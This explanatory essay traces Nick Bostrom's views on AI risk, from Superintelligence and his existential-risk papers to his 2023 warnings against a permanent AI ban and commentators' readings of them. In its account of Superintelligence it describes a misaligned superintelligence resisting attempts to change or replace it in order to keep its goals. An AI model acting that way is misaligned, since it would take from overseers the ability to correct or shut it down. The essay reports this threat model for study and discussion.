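# Nick Bostrom's warnings against never building advanced AI

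## Who is Nick Bostrom, and what had he argued about AI before 2023?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who studies the long-term future of humanity and the technologies that could end or transform it. He is best known for his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence to a wide public. In 2023 he began to also warn that fear of AI could grow until the world gave up the technology for good, which he thinks would be a catastrophe too.

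Bostrom may now think AI is less dangerous than he did in 2014, or he may think it is just as dangerous but give more weight to what humanity would lose without it. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of his earlier work, because he was already writing about the harm of never developing advanced technology in 2002, twelve years before the book that made him famous for warning about the dangers of AI.

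Bostrom came to the subject as a transhumanist, part of a movement whose members hope to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other limits of human biology. He had joined about two decades earlier, according to *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile. He was in Yale University's philosophy department when he published *Existential risks* (2002), and soon moved to Oxford. There, in 2005, he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, partly to study the risks named in that paper, according to *Existential Risk*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He directed the institute until it closed on 16 April 2024.

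Bostrom's transhumanist background helps explain his writing on AI. *Nick Bostrom An Introduction*, a draft guide to his main themes, lists three of humanity's biggest problems: death, which people fail to see as a tragedy because they have learnt to accept it; the risk of extinction this century; and that life could be so much better than it is. Advanced AI might solve the problem of death and make life much better, but it might also cause extinction. In much of his writing on AI, Bostrom tries to weigh these possibilities against each other.

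### The argument of *Superintelligence*

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind far more capable than the most gifted people at almost everything, from scientific discovery to sound judgement and dealing with others. A chess computer does not qualify, since it is good at only one thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, does not qualify either. However, Bostrom thought then that the step from a roughly human-level system to a superintelligent one might take days rather than years.

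Bostrom's central argument in the 2014 book is that an AI system far more intelligent than people could come to control their fate, much as humans control the fate of gorillas because of a modest advantage in general intelligence. The system's designers would choose its goals, and they could easily choose badly. Bostrom's example from 2003 is a system whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Such a system would have a reason to keep its original goal, since it could foresee that changing the goal would lead to fewer paperclips. It would therefore resist attempts to change or replace it, and it would succeed because it would be more capable than the people making those attempts. Bostrom called the task of preventing such an outcome the control problem, and wrote in the preface that humanity looks likely to get only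 one chance at it. Most researchers now speak of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

In 2003 Bostrom had offered the step about goals as a reassurance. He argued that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, because a true friend does not want to become an enemy. But by the same reasoning, a superintelligence that starts out with the wrong goals will keep them, so nearly everything depends on the work people do before they switch on the first system.

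The book opens with a fable in which a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl chick and raise it as a helper. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, objects that they should learn how to tame owls before they bring one home, and Bostrom dedicates the book to him and his followers. Bostrom was guarded about his forecasts. He said that he was not predicting an imminent breakthrough, that superintelligence seemed "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, and that many of the book's points were probably wrong, though less wrong than the usual assumption that people could safely ignore the matter.

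### Existential risk includes survival without progress

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom defined existential risks as those that threaten either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most discussion since then has been about the first half, extinction. The second half covers futures in which intelligent life survives but falls far short of its potential, which he later warned could happen if advanced AI is never built.

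Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. Bangs are sudden extinctions, caused for example by a badly programmed superintelligence, nuclear war or engineered viruses. In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity never develops into what he calls posthumanity, a civilisation with capacities far beyond present ones. In a shriek, humanity reaches that stage but realises only a narrow band of what was possible. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses what was worth having.

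Crunches are the most relevant kind here. A crunch could result from a collapse from which people never recover, a technical barrier too hard to cross, or a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world, secures its government with advanced surveillance or mind control, and permanently holds back technology. Bostrom added that a crunch could happen without a world government, because many societies in history have stood still for long periods and progress may be less inevitable than it looks. He concluded that people should not blame technology for creating existential risks, since failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, and without technology there would be no chance of avoiding one.

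That last claim is weaker than it sounds because, as Bostrom acknowledges, it follows from his definition. A reader can accept every factual statement in the paper and still not consider it a disaster if a stable, decent human society never becomes posthuman.

He thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster, from all causes, below 25%. But he judged a crunch much less probable than a bang, and advised readers to keep it in mind without letting it dominate their thinking. If technological and economic development were to slow down substantially for some reason, however, he wrote that "we would have to take a closer look at the crunch scenarios".

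Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave the idea a new name and a fuller defence. The four kinds became human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defined as having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. He divided it further:

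- unrecovered collapse, where humanity loses much of its present capability and never gets it back;
- recurrent collapse, an endless cycle of ruin and rebuilding;
- plateauing, where progress flattens out somewhere above today's level and far below maturity.

His example of plateauing is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

Bostrom's defence rests on what such a civilisation would miss. A mature one could settle space, change and improve human biology, and build superintelligent minds, and so produce enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Losing that chance permanently is, on the face of it, an enormous loss, and Bostrom called the three non-extinction classes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction itself. Because he expected a mature civilisation to be able to build superintelligent minds, a ban on advanced AI, whether by law or by stigma, fits his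 definition of stagnation if it lasts forever. But he did not think a plateau was close, since rapid social and technological change made one look less imminent. The longer the period considered, the more likely it also is that a plateau will end, in either progress or decline.

Both papers contain the same rule of thumb, which he named maxipok. It says to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, a world that keeps itself safe by stopping development forever has not reached an OK outcome, though a world that stops temporarily still can.

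### What a delay costs, and to whom

Bostrom's answer on whether to delay advanced AI depends on whose lives count. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* he distinguished two ways of judging a policy. On the person-affecting view, a policy is judged only by the interests of those who already exist or who will exist whatever is decided. In practice, these are mostly people now alive. On the impersonal view, everyone counts equally, whenever they live, and bringing new people into existence has great value if their lives are worth living.

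Bostrom made the impersonal case first, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with what looks like an argument for colonising space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, holds about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each could power perhaps 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. Assuming a life lasts a century, Bostrom calculates that the supercluster could support some 10³⁸ lives per century, so each second of delay in colonising it loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If computer-based minds are impossible and each star instead supports ten billion ordinary humans, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

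But Bostrom then argues that the chance of ever colonizing space matters far more than the date, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause would last for years or decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Bostrom does not spell out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let T be the number of years for which a civilisation can use these resources, P the probability that it ever does, and d the delay in years. If value accrues evenly over time, the expected total is proportional to P × (T − d). Raising P by 0.01 adds at least as much value as a delay of 0.01 × T removes. If T is a billion years, that delay is 10 million years. The result assumes that future lives count in full, with little or no discount for distance in time, and that a good civilisation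 would keep creating them.

A pause, a deliberate and temporary halt, increases d, and on these numbers almost any pause that makes AI even slightly safer is worth the delay. But if humanity cannot settle space on this scale without superintelligence, a permanent ban reduces P, and therefore the whole sum, to zero. The 2003 paper is about technology in general, and Bostrom did not draw this contrast for AI, but someone who accepts his arithmetic can tolerate a century's delay and still strongly oppose a ban.

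The last part of *Astronomical Waste* is about people now alive. If none of them will live to see the colonisation of space, sudden extinction would take an average of some 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. Bostrom called this a large disaster, in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not overriding. The stakes are much higher if advanced technology might halt ageing within their lifetimes. He thought it unwarranted to put the probability of that below about 1%, and the benefit could be billions of years of subjective life. Someone with the person-affecting view must then balance the risk of people dying of old age before the technology arrives against the risk of everyone dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom wrote that this should lead such a person to emphasise speed, while someone with the impersonal view should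 always choose safety when the two conflict.

The same thought appears in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". *Superintelligence 27*, a post from a weekly online reading group on the book, explains that people now alive are at risk of dying within the next century, and advanced technology may save them. But it adds that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life, existing people have far more to lose from extinction, so holders of the person-affecting view should fear catastrophe again and think hard before trading safety for speed.

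Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, gives the person-affecting view about a page in a main text of some 260. He first set out the strategic picture from the impersonal view, then introduced the person-affecting view as a complication. In the book's closing sentence he calls the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority (at least from an impersonal and secular perspective)", and adds the aim of a "compassionate and jubilant" use of what the universe offers. The words in brackets leave room for the person-affecting view but don't develop it. His 2026 paper on timing, which he argues mainly from the standpoint of people alive today, is therefore a real change of emphasis.

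### From "as soon as possible" to a case for waiting

Between 2003 and 2014, Bostrom became more cautious about how soon to build advanced AI. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* discusses whether to delay or accelerate development. He wrote that a superintelligence could end disease and poverty and offer an indefinite lifespan, and he described ways in which one could go wrong. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built it "with great care, as soon as possible". He had said something similar in 2002. Both times, his main argument was that AI should come before other dangerous technologies because it could protect humanity against them.

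In *Superintelligence* he kept that argument but pointed out that it depends on the assumption that building superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens, which he now thought was false. Researchers had only recently recognised the control problem and had found most of their best ideas within the previous decade, so more decades would probably bring a good deal more progress. He called this "a very strong consideration against extremely early arrival dates". He also thought societies might become more peaceful, better informed and better at coordinating.

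To assess how a delay would affect safety, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity is exposed to it. A step risk comes with a single transition, like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He treated superintelligence as mainly a step risk and judged present state risks to be low. On that view, a decade's delay would add very little danger from other sources and might make the transition considerably safer.

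This depends on the estimate of present dangers, and *Superintelligence 27* includes an objection to that estimate from Kenzi Amodei. Nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, so some step between an empty planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. A runaway AI that spread through space would also be visible, so AI is a poor candidate for that step. If the hard step lies ahead of humanity, some other danger is probably larger than people think, and waiting is less safe than Bostrom supposed. He had discussed the same puzzle in 2002 and thought the hard step could well lie in the past, in the origin of life or of complex cells. That seems a reasonable reply, though it only makes the objection uncertain.

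He also wrote that people ought to slow or even reverse the development of civilisation if they knew that some coming step was certain to destroy humanity, so that more generations could live before the end. But he thought it would be "overly pessimistic" to be so confident of doom. Even in his most alarming book, then, he treated slowing down as a way of preparing for superintelligence.

### How far he would go for safety

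Bostrom still supported strong safeguards. In the 2002 paper he imagined that a laboratory had built a general-purpose nanotechnology assembler, that others were close behind, and that self-replicating weapons were much easier to make than defences. He argued that states should then restrict the technology until the defences were ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he was prepared to accept force, including a pre-emptive strike on a sovereign nation. But the restriction would be a temporary limit on how people used assemblers, and he said it need not be a ban.

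By 2013 Bostrom was comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn nothing fatal. If it keeps drawing without better coordination, surveillance or control of dangerous information, it may one day draw a black ball, an invention that is easy to make, hugely destructive and impossible to defend against. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops this image and considers mass surveillance as one of the safeguards. A critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, presents the paper as an argument for a larger state with global reach, and as a threat to political liberty and technological progress. A commenter on the essay objected that Bostrom also discusses the downsides of surveillance and global government. The essayist partly conceded, replying that Bostrom claimed only that a vulnerable world would give a reason for such measures, in proportion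 to how likely the hypothesis is, and that other reasons could outweigh it.

Bostrom shared the worry about liberty. In 2002 he imagined a world government that used advanced surveillance to stop progress forever. In *Superintelligence* he listed surveillance among the developments that lower some existential risks and raise others, since it helps states coordinate and stop terrorists but could also make a totalitarian regime permanently stable. A world with enough control to prevent the invention of a civilization-destroying technology would have much of what it needed to block every other new technology too.

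Many readers noticed mainly Bostrom's caution. The New Yorker quoted the best-known image from *Superintelligence*, in which "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies found Bostrom's notion of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because he treated risk as a threat. That fairly describes his tone in those years but not his aims, since his own definition of existential risk included failing to reach a posthuman future.

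### What a reader could have concluded in 2022

Bostrom's work up to 2022 suggests that he wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and to take its time. He could be quoted in support of long delays, strict international controls and, in an emergency, force. But there was no good reason to call him an opponent of AI, and no basis at all for thinking he would regard a permanent ban as safe.

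They would probably not have expected him to spend any time warning against a permanent ban. He had listed one as a catastrophe, but he thought crunches much less likely than bangs and did not think plateauing was imminent. In 2003 he had also written that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will likely develop it sooner or later. Deciding that the world might actually stop could have been enough to make him start warning about a permanent ban, even if his values and his estimate of the danger from AI stayed the same.

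## What did he say in 2023 and 2024 about too much fear of AI?

In a November 2023 interview with Florence Read for UnHerd, a British online magazine, Bostrom said he had begun to worry that the world might never build advanced AI. UnHerd (2023) released the video on 10 November. An edited text followed on 12 November, according to The Browser's *Nick Things*, a list of recommended reading. Only the video includes the exchange in which Bostrom seems to say that he regrets his focus on risk.

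Governments had just begun to act on AI. On 30 October President Biden had signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. On 1 and 2 November the British government had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Bostrom mentioned both, and said it was striking how far public discussion had moved in six to twelve months. Before that, most people had treated the subject as science fiction and top policymakers had not worried about it. He thought the main cause was technical progress, since people could see how much OpenAI's language models had improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

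### Most of the interview is about dangers

In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) estimated that the first 80% of the video is about existential risk, and he quoted most of the rest. Read began by asking what existential risk means, and Bostrom repeated his old definition. One example he gave of a catastrophe short of extinction was a totalitarian surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow.

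Read then asked how close the world was to an AI system beyond human control. Bostrom said he saw no clear barrier to systems reaching that level in the next year or two, though he did not think this the most likely outcome. One reason for his uncertainty was "grokking", where a model improves slowly by memorising examples and then suddenly gets much better because it has found the underlying principle. In the video he also said he still expected the takeoff (the step from human-level AI to superintelligence) to be fast, at least compared with what most people expected.

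He argued that AI removes a practical limit on government surveillance. Governments have been able to collect phone calls and social media posts in bulk for a couple of decades, but they needed a human analyst to read any one person's messages. An AI system could estimate what every citizen thinks of the government and write a separate persuasive message for each of them. A regime could combine this with facial recognition and credit card records, and perhaps make itself impossible to overthrow. UnHerd titled the video "Nick Bostrom: How AI Will Lead to Tyranny", which overstates his claim that AI could make tyranny possible.

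His account of alignment was close to the one in *Superintelligence*, including the warning that "we might need to get that right on the first try". He stressed that a method for steering AI has to keep working even when developers no longer understand what the system is doing.

He also wanted people to take digital minds seriously, meaning AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. He thought the capacity to suffer might be enough to give a system moral status. But a system that was not conscious might have some too, if it had goals, a conception of itself as lasting through time, and the ability to form reciprocal relationships. He feared a future in which most minds are digital and people oppress them. He expected this to be hard to prevent because, even though animals have faces, people already struggle to feel enough empathy for them.

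### A "permafrost"

Bostrom warned about too much fear when Read asked him about the benefits of AI. He said the benefits were enormous and that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence". He thought every path to a really great future eventually led through superintelligence. He then said the transition would bring major risks and that people needed to be "super-careful" with it.

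He then said that in the last year or so he had started "slightly worrying" that the world might overshoot, with concern about AI rising past its best level and stopping useful or necessary development. At the extreme, this could lead to a "permafrost" in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He said this still seemed unlikely, "but less unlikely than it did a year ago". Read asked whether he meant a kind of AI nihilism. He agreed, and described a world where AI had become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it.

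Bostrom said there should be more concern about AI than there was, but that he wanted people to "reach the optimal level of concern and stop there". A little later he put the best level "slightly" above the current one, and said AI was more dangerous than most people had realised.

These statements are consistent, because concern can be too low today and still be rising so fast that it will soon be too high. But the urgency of the warning depends on the word "slightly". If the best level of concern is only a little above the level of November 2023, another year or two of rising concern could overshoot it. Overshoot is a distant problem if the best level is far higher, and warning about it early could slow an increase that is still needed. Bostrom did not say how he had judged the size of this gap, and he gave no probability for a permanent ban.

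He explained why he thought concern about AI might not stop at the right level. People move in herds, he said, and criticism of AI could become a stampede. The world might then decide to wait a thousand years before developing AI, and he thought civilisation was unlikely to stay on track for that long. Humanity might die out from something else, such as synthetic biology, without ever trying AI, so he would rather have AI before any radical revolution in biotechnology.

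### What UnHerd's editors left out

The transcript that Mowshowitz quotes is longer than UnHerd's text, and Bostrom is more careful in it. In the video he called the increase in attention to AI's risks "welcome", because people had neglected those risks for decades and could have used the time to prepare. UnHerd cut that remark but kept his worry that fear of AI could go too far.

A second cut made a ban sound closer. In the edited text, Bostrom says, "There may pretty much be a permanent ban on AI." In the video, he asks Read to imagine plotting how far the attitudes of the public and policymakers have moved in the past year. If they move as far again in each of the next three years, he says, the world will pretty much have arrived at a permanent ban.

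That is a weaker claim, and there is little evidence for it. Bostrom said that attention to AI risk had started from almost nothing, so we can't infer much from one year of fast growth about where it would level off. He also thought the growth came mainly from people seeing the technology improve. The same improvement would make AI more useful, and so harder to give up.

The editors also removed his explanation of how a ban could become permanent. In the video, Bostrom said that AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship could fix in place whatever the orthodoxy happened to be in five or ten years. Without such tools, a wave of hostility to AI might pass within a generation, since public opinion usually changes. But if the orthodoxy by then was that nobody should build superintelligence, the world might never build it. The permafrost he had in mind therefore need not be a world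 without AI, since existing AI systems could help to enforce the ban on more advanced ones.

Read said that people needed a "Goldilocks" level of feeling about AI. Bostrom replied that he worried public concern was more like "a big wrecking ball" that nobody could control precisely. The image suggests that he was partly worried about campaigning itself, because someone who spreads alarm to get careful safety work may get a blanket ban instead. UnHerd kept a version of Read's remark but left out Bostrom's comparison.

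### Did he regret his focus on risk?

The largest cut is an exchange about Bostrom's own career. Read said that interviewers, including those on her own show, often ask scholars of existential risk to talk about terrifying futures. She then asked, "Do you regret that focus on risk?" Bostrom answered "Yeah", then gave a reason.

His reason was that "there was this deficit for decades". He had thought it obvious that AI would eventually succeed and that people would then face the hard and risky problem of controlling it. Yet perhaps ten thousand people were building AI while "five or something" were thinking about how to control it. Now that others recognised the problem, he thought there was less need to add to the concern.

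This reason does not support Bostrom's "Yeah". If almost nobody was working on a serious danger, he was right to draw attention to it and would have nothing to regret. He gave a reason to spend his time differently from now on. Mowshowitz noticed the same problem, and wrote that on Bostrom's account it had been right to raise concern in 2014 and until at least the middle of 2023. Bostrom may have said "Yeah" only to take up the question, as people often do in conversation. Or he may have regretted saying so little about the opposite danger. That would be a regret about emphasis, since his 2002 and 2013 papers had both listed permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

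Bostrom's next answer also makes it very hard to argue that he had stopped worrying about AI, although its first word alone could give the opposite impression. Read suggested that the "doomerist" work was done and that Bostrom could move on to other things. Bostrom said "Yeah" again, but added that opinion was "wobbly", that some people still dismissed the risks or did not think about them, and that there should still be more concern.

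### Interviews in 2024

Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, his book about life after AI has solved humanity's practical problems, in March 2024. In May he told WIRED that the leading developers of advanced AI should be able to pause, but that he distrusted proposals that could turn into a permanent ban.

He also sounded less sure than he had in November about what would help. According to The Decoder's report on the WIRED interview, *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways than turning us into paperclips*, he said that the debate about AI risk was "all over the place" and that he felt "very in the dark" despite decades of work on the subject. He accepted that more immediate problems such as discrimination, privacy and intellectual property deserved attention too. He found it hard to work out which actions make things better or worse. Someone can be unsure about that and still be confident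 that the danger is large, so the remark is poor evidence that he had come to think AI safe.

The Decoder also lists the forces Bostrom saw driving AI forward: economic gains, scientific advances, new medicines, clean energy and military advantage. These help explain why he kept calling a permanent ban unlikely. To last, a ban would have to withstand all of them in every country able to build advanced AI.

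In *The path to utopia*, an August episode of his podcast Clearer Thinking, Greenberg (2024) asked Bostrom whether recent advances had changed his views in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom said that the book had held up really well in broad outline and that "I haven't changed my mind", except that he could now see more of the detail. He was surprised by how human-like the current systems were. A language model could do better work if the user gave it a pep talk or told it that somebody's job depended on the answer, an idea that would have seemed ridiculous ten or twenty years earlier.

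Greenberg had asked about developments in technology, so this answer doesn't show whether Bostrom had changed his mind about how much would be lost by going without AI. But it is his most direct statement from these two years that he still stood by the book.

In 2023 Bostrom told Read that all paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. He later weakened this claim when Greenberg asked whether humanity could reach utopia without it, answering that in principle it could get most of the same benefits, or perhaps almost all of them. He said that, given unlimited time, people could write a separate piece of software for every intellectual task in the economy. He thought this unrealistic, because it is much easier to build one AI system that can learn all the tasks. His 2023 claim was therefore a judgement about what is practical, and it depends on his view that civilisation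 is unlikely to survive for the very long time the slow route would take.

By autumn 2024, the possibility of never building AI had become a standard topic in conversations with Bostrom. In *AI Utopia*, an episode of his podcast released on 30 September, the writer Sam Harris listed "the failure of alignment and the failure to make progress" as twin concerns (Harris, 2024). This is Harris's own summary, and it gives the two failures more equal weight than Bostrom did in the UnHerd interview.

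### Bans, stigma and ordinary rules

When Bostrom warned about too much fear in these interviews, he talked about stigma and a permanent ban. He said very little about ordinary regulation, such as requirements to test systems or report on them. He told Read that the US executive order and the British summit were signs that people were paying attention, and did not say that either had gone too far.

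The safety measure he described to her in most detail was testing before release, which he welcomed. He hoped that developers would check that each new generation of systems could not help someone make biological weapons or commit cybercrime. OpenAI had kept GPT-4 for about half a year before releasing it and used some of that time for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies were running such tests voluntarily, and Bostrom did not say whether a law should require them.

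He went further in his episode with Greenberg, which appeared on 25 August 2024. He said that governance, regulation and oversight might be necessary to make sure that researchers solve the alignment problem in time and that developers then use the solutions. He did not bring up a permanent ban.

These interviews therefore offer little support for opposing AI regulation in general. Bostrom did not explain how a rule about testing might grow into a ban on development. The scenario he described to Read starts with public opinion instead. People come to see AI as shameful, nobody dares to defend it, and surveillance and censorship then stop them from changing their minds.

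## How did commentators read the change?

UnHerd released its video of Bostrom on 10 November 2023. The same day, Jordan Chase-Young wrote in a long tweet that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk" and now worried that a fearful herd would crush AI. Below this he posted a transcript of roughly the last fifth of the conversation. Several people who thought the danger from AI was exaggerated took this as a recantation and welcomed Bostrom to their side. People who feared AI mostly replied that they already believed most of what he had said.

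It matters which commentators were right, because people who take back a warning have usually decided that the danger is smaller than they thought.

### The case that he had recanted

Chase-Young had some support for his summary, since Bostrom answered "Yeah" when Read asked whether he regretted his focus on risk. But in the same transcript Bostrom says that there should be more concern about AI, that it is more dangerous than most people have realised, and that a permanent ban is unlikely. The transcript was enough to show that the summary was one-sided, even without the full video. Mowshowitz, in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, called the summary highly misleading. He did not call it a lie, and he thanked Chase-Young for posting so much of the transcript.

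Louis Anslow, reacting to Chase-Young's tweet, wrote that Bostrom had "broken ranks". Anslow is a writer who curates Pessimists Archive, a project on the history of technophobia, according to his author page at The Daily Beast. In a tweet of 11 November, he described Bostrom as "admitting that AI panic feels out of control right now". This misstated Bostrom, who had said he worried "a little bit" that criticism of AI could become a stampede and then run out of control, not that it already had.

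The economist Tyler Cowen linked to Chase-Young's tweet on his blog, Marginal Revolution, with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". He was joking about the investor Peter Thiel, who had called Bostrom the Antichrist several times and apparently meant it, according to Mowshowitz. Thiel, who has invested in AI companies, was also among the first to warn that fear could lead governments to overregulate AI and do more harm than good, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*. When Bostrom began to worry about too much fear, he sounded like an ally of Thiel.

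Cowen's joke is too short to show what he made of the interview. He had less reason than most to share Bostrom's new worry, because by Mowshowitz's account he has argued that nobody can hold back AGI for very long when the incentives to build it are so strong. If that is true, a permanent ban is nearly impossible. Mowshowitz complained that some people switch between arguing that AI can't be stopped and arguing that it could be stopped so easily that everyone must hurry, depending on which suits them at the time.

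The longest account of the change as a recantation is The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, which announces an "about-face" that could help save the world. Anslow probably wrote it, since he writes for the site, and the article includes his tweet and makes his argument. It must have come out after that tweet and before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, since the writer calls the Act "impending".

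The writer acknowledged the evidence on the other side, reporting that Bostrom still thought there was too little concern about AI, that a ban was unlikely, and that a ban was less likely than AI turning against humanity. The last point seems to be an inference, since Bostrom made no such comparison when he talked about a ban, but it is a fair one given that he wanted more concern. The writer then rejected that comparison as "ignorant of history". He argued that opposition to nuclear power and genetic engineering has done real damage, while the danger from superintelligent AI is theoretical and belongs in science fiction.

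So this writer and Bostrom still disagreed about whether AI is dangerous, which they would not have if Bostrom had recanted. The headline also refers to doomers in the plural, but Bostrom is the only one in the article who concedes anything. The article mentions two others, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, as people who had not conceded.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen responded only with "FFS", an abbreviated swear phrase that expresses exasperation. Of the responses Mowshowitz had seen from people who play down the risk, he thought this was the only one that did not misdescribe Bostrom's position. Andreessen gave no reason, but he may have been annoyed that Bostrom still wanted more concern about AI or had taken so long to notice the downside of such concern.

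### The case that he had said little new

Chase-Young, Anslow and Cowen all relied on the end of the interview, as did the Daily Beast for every remark it quoted. Mowshowitz listened to the whole interview, including the much longer part about the dangers, where Bostrom also notes that people will remove any safeguards from open-source models. To Mowshowitz, Bostrom did not sound as if he had many regrets about focusing on risk.

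He found four main claims in the part that Chase-Young had transcribed:

- never building AGI would be a tragedy;
- there is now a chance, though an unlikely one, that this will happen;
- Bostrom regrets focusing only on the risks;
- biotechnology and nanotechnology could also destroy humanity, and AGI could help to prevent that.

Mowshowitz found only the regret unusual among people worried about AI. He could not think of anyone who explicitly denied the first claim or the last, and said that Yudkowsky and his closest colleagues sometimes affirm both. He thought that nobody reasoning clearly, including Bostrom, would ever have put the chance of never building AGI at zero.

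Yudkowsky's agreement is important because he had argued in TIME magazine that spring that a pause was not enough and that AI development should be shut down. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for very high estimates of the danger. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, answered Chase-Young's tweet by quoting something he had written in June 2022, more than a year before Bostrom's interview. He had written that MIRI's leaders believed never building AGI would be "the worst catastrophe in history" and would lose nearly all of the future's value. People can therefore think that AI is very likely to kill everyone and also that never building it would be a catastrophe, so Bostrom's saying the latter is not evidence that he had become less afraid.

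Mowshowitz still found plenty to disagree with. He thought never building AGI would be far less tragic than everyone dying, and he would give up AGI if he had to choose. He would accept building it if the risk of extinction were low enough. He put his limit somewhere above 2% and far below 50%, and thought the actual risk was well over it.

Bensinger called both outcomes catastrophic, but he thought society was "hugely more likely" to do too little about AI than too much, and that doing too little would also do far more harm. Asked to sketch a future in which humanity survives, he usually described society overreacting somewhat and taking much too long to build AGI. In his view, success in a messy world would look roughly like that, whereas Bostrom worried that the overreaction would never end.

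Bensinger suggested that Bostrom might disagree with him because Bostrom thinks AI is easier to regulate, or thinks the risk is lower. If the risk explanation is right, Bostrom's warning about overshoot would be a sign that he had come to fear AI less. Mowshowitz offered two explanations that don't require such a change. He wrote that philosophers like Bostrom often think in terms of permanent outcomes, so Bostrom takes seriously the idea that a ban could last forever. Bostrom also seems to worry more than Bensinger about what else could go wrong while humanity waits. Both explanations fit what Bostrom told Read about synthetic biology and about censorship fixing an orthodoxy in place.

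Mowshowitz also suspected that Bensinger had overestimated how far Bostrom had moved. Bensinger said he disagreed that there was a "strong chance" of overreaction, but Bostrom had called overreaction unlikely. Mowshowitz blamed the way Chase-Young and others had framed the discussion. If he was right, their framing misled even Bensinger, who shared most of Bostrom's views.

The weakest part of Mowshowitz's own reading is his guess that Bostrom regretted writing exclusively about existential risks without mentioning overshoot. He had asked GPT-4 about the change. Its answer was that the interview added nuance to *Superintelligence* without contradicting it, and it identified no earlier comment by Bostrom on the question. Bostrom had not warned before 2023 that fear of AI in particular could halt progress for good, but he had counted permanent stagnation among the existential disasters since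 2002. The case that the interview restated his earlier views is therefore stronger than Mowshowitz realised. Mowshowitz still saw "a substantial shift in emphasis" since an old question-and-answer session in which Bostrom, asked whether to build AI, said not any time soon.

Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, doubted that it was useful to ask whether people were too worried or not worried enough. He expected society to make both mistakes at once, taking dramatic steps that help very little while failing to take simple ones that would help a lot. This is a good objection to Bostrom's talk of an "optimal level of concern", which treats concern as a single quantity. Two countries could be equally alarmed, yet one could ban useful medical software while the other properly tested its most powerful models. Bostrom's wrecking ball image suggests he saw part of the problem himself.

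### Bostrom the optimist, 2024 and 2025

After *Deep Utopia*, journalists told a simpler story, in which Bostrom had gone from frightening people about AI to looking on the bright side. WIRED's headline for its May 2024 interview, reproduced in Best of AI's *Nick Bostrom Made the World Fear AI* (2024), contrasts the fear he had caused with a new question, "What if It Fixes Everything?" Scott Alexander's reading in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* was similar. He wrote that Bostrom had become famous for asking what happens if technology is really bad, and that the new book "breaks from his usual oeuvre" with the question of what happens if it is really good.

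That is accurate about what made Bostrom famous but less so about his work as a whole, since he was a transhumanist long before he wrote *Superintelligence*. Someone can also write a book about what would follow if everything went well without having come to think it probably will.

Some interviewers asked Bostrom directly about the change. In July 2024, the journalist Robert Wright's conversation with him included a segment of nearly eight minutes titled "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?" (Wright 2024). In an episode of Greenberg's podcast released the next month, Bostrom said he had not changed his mind about *Superintelligence*.

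The headlines varied, even on the same site. In September 2025 the technology site Futurism published *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025). The article drew on an interview with the London Standard in which Bostrom said he was "quite impressed" by the speed of progress and thought the world was on track for AGI. Eight months later Futurism published *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, with a headline that went on to say we have to take that risk. Its writer thought he seemed to be "changing tack".

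### Reactions to the 2026 paper

In between, Bostrom had published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which argues that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. The paper is much better evidence of a change than anything in the UnHerd interview. But he adopted the person-affecting view only for the paper, and set aside the effect of extinction on future generations. Readers' sense of how much he had changed depended a good deal on whether they noticed these restrictions.

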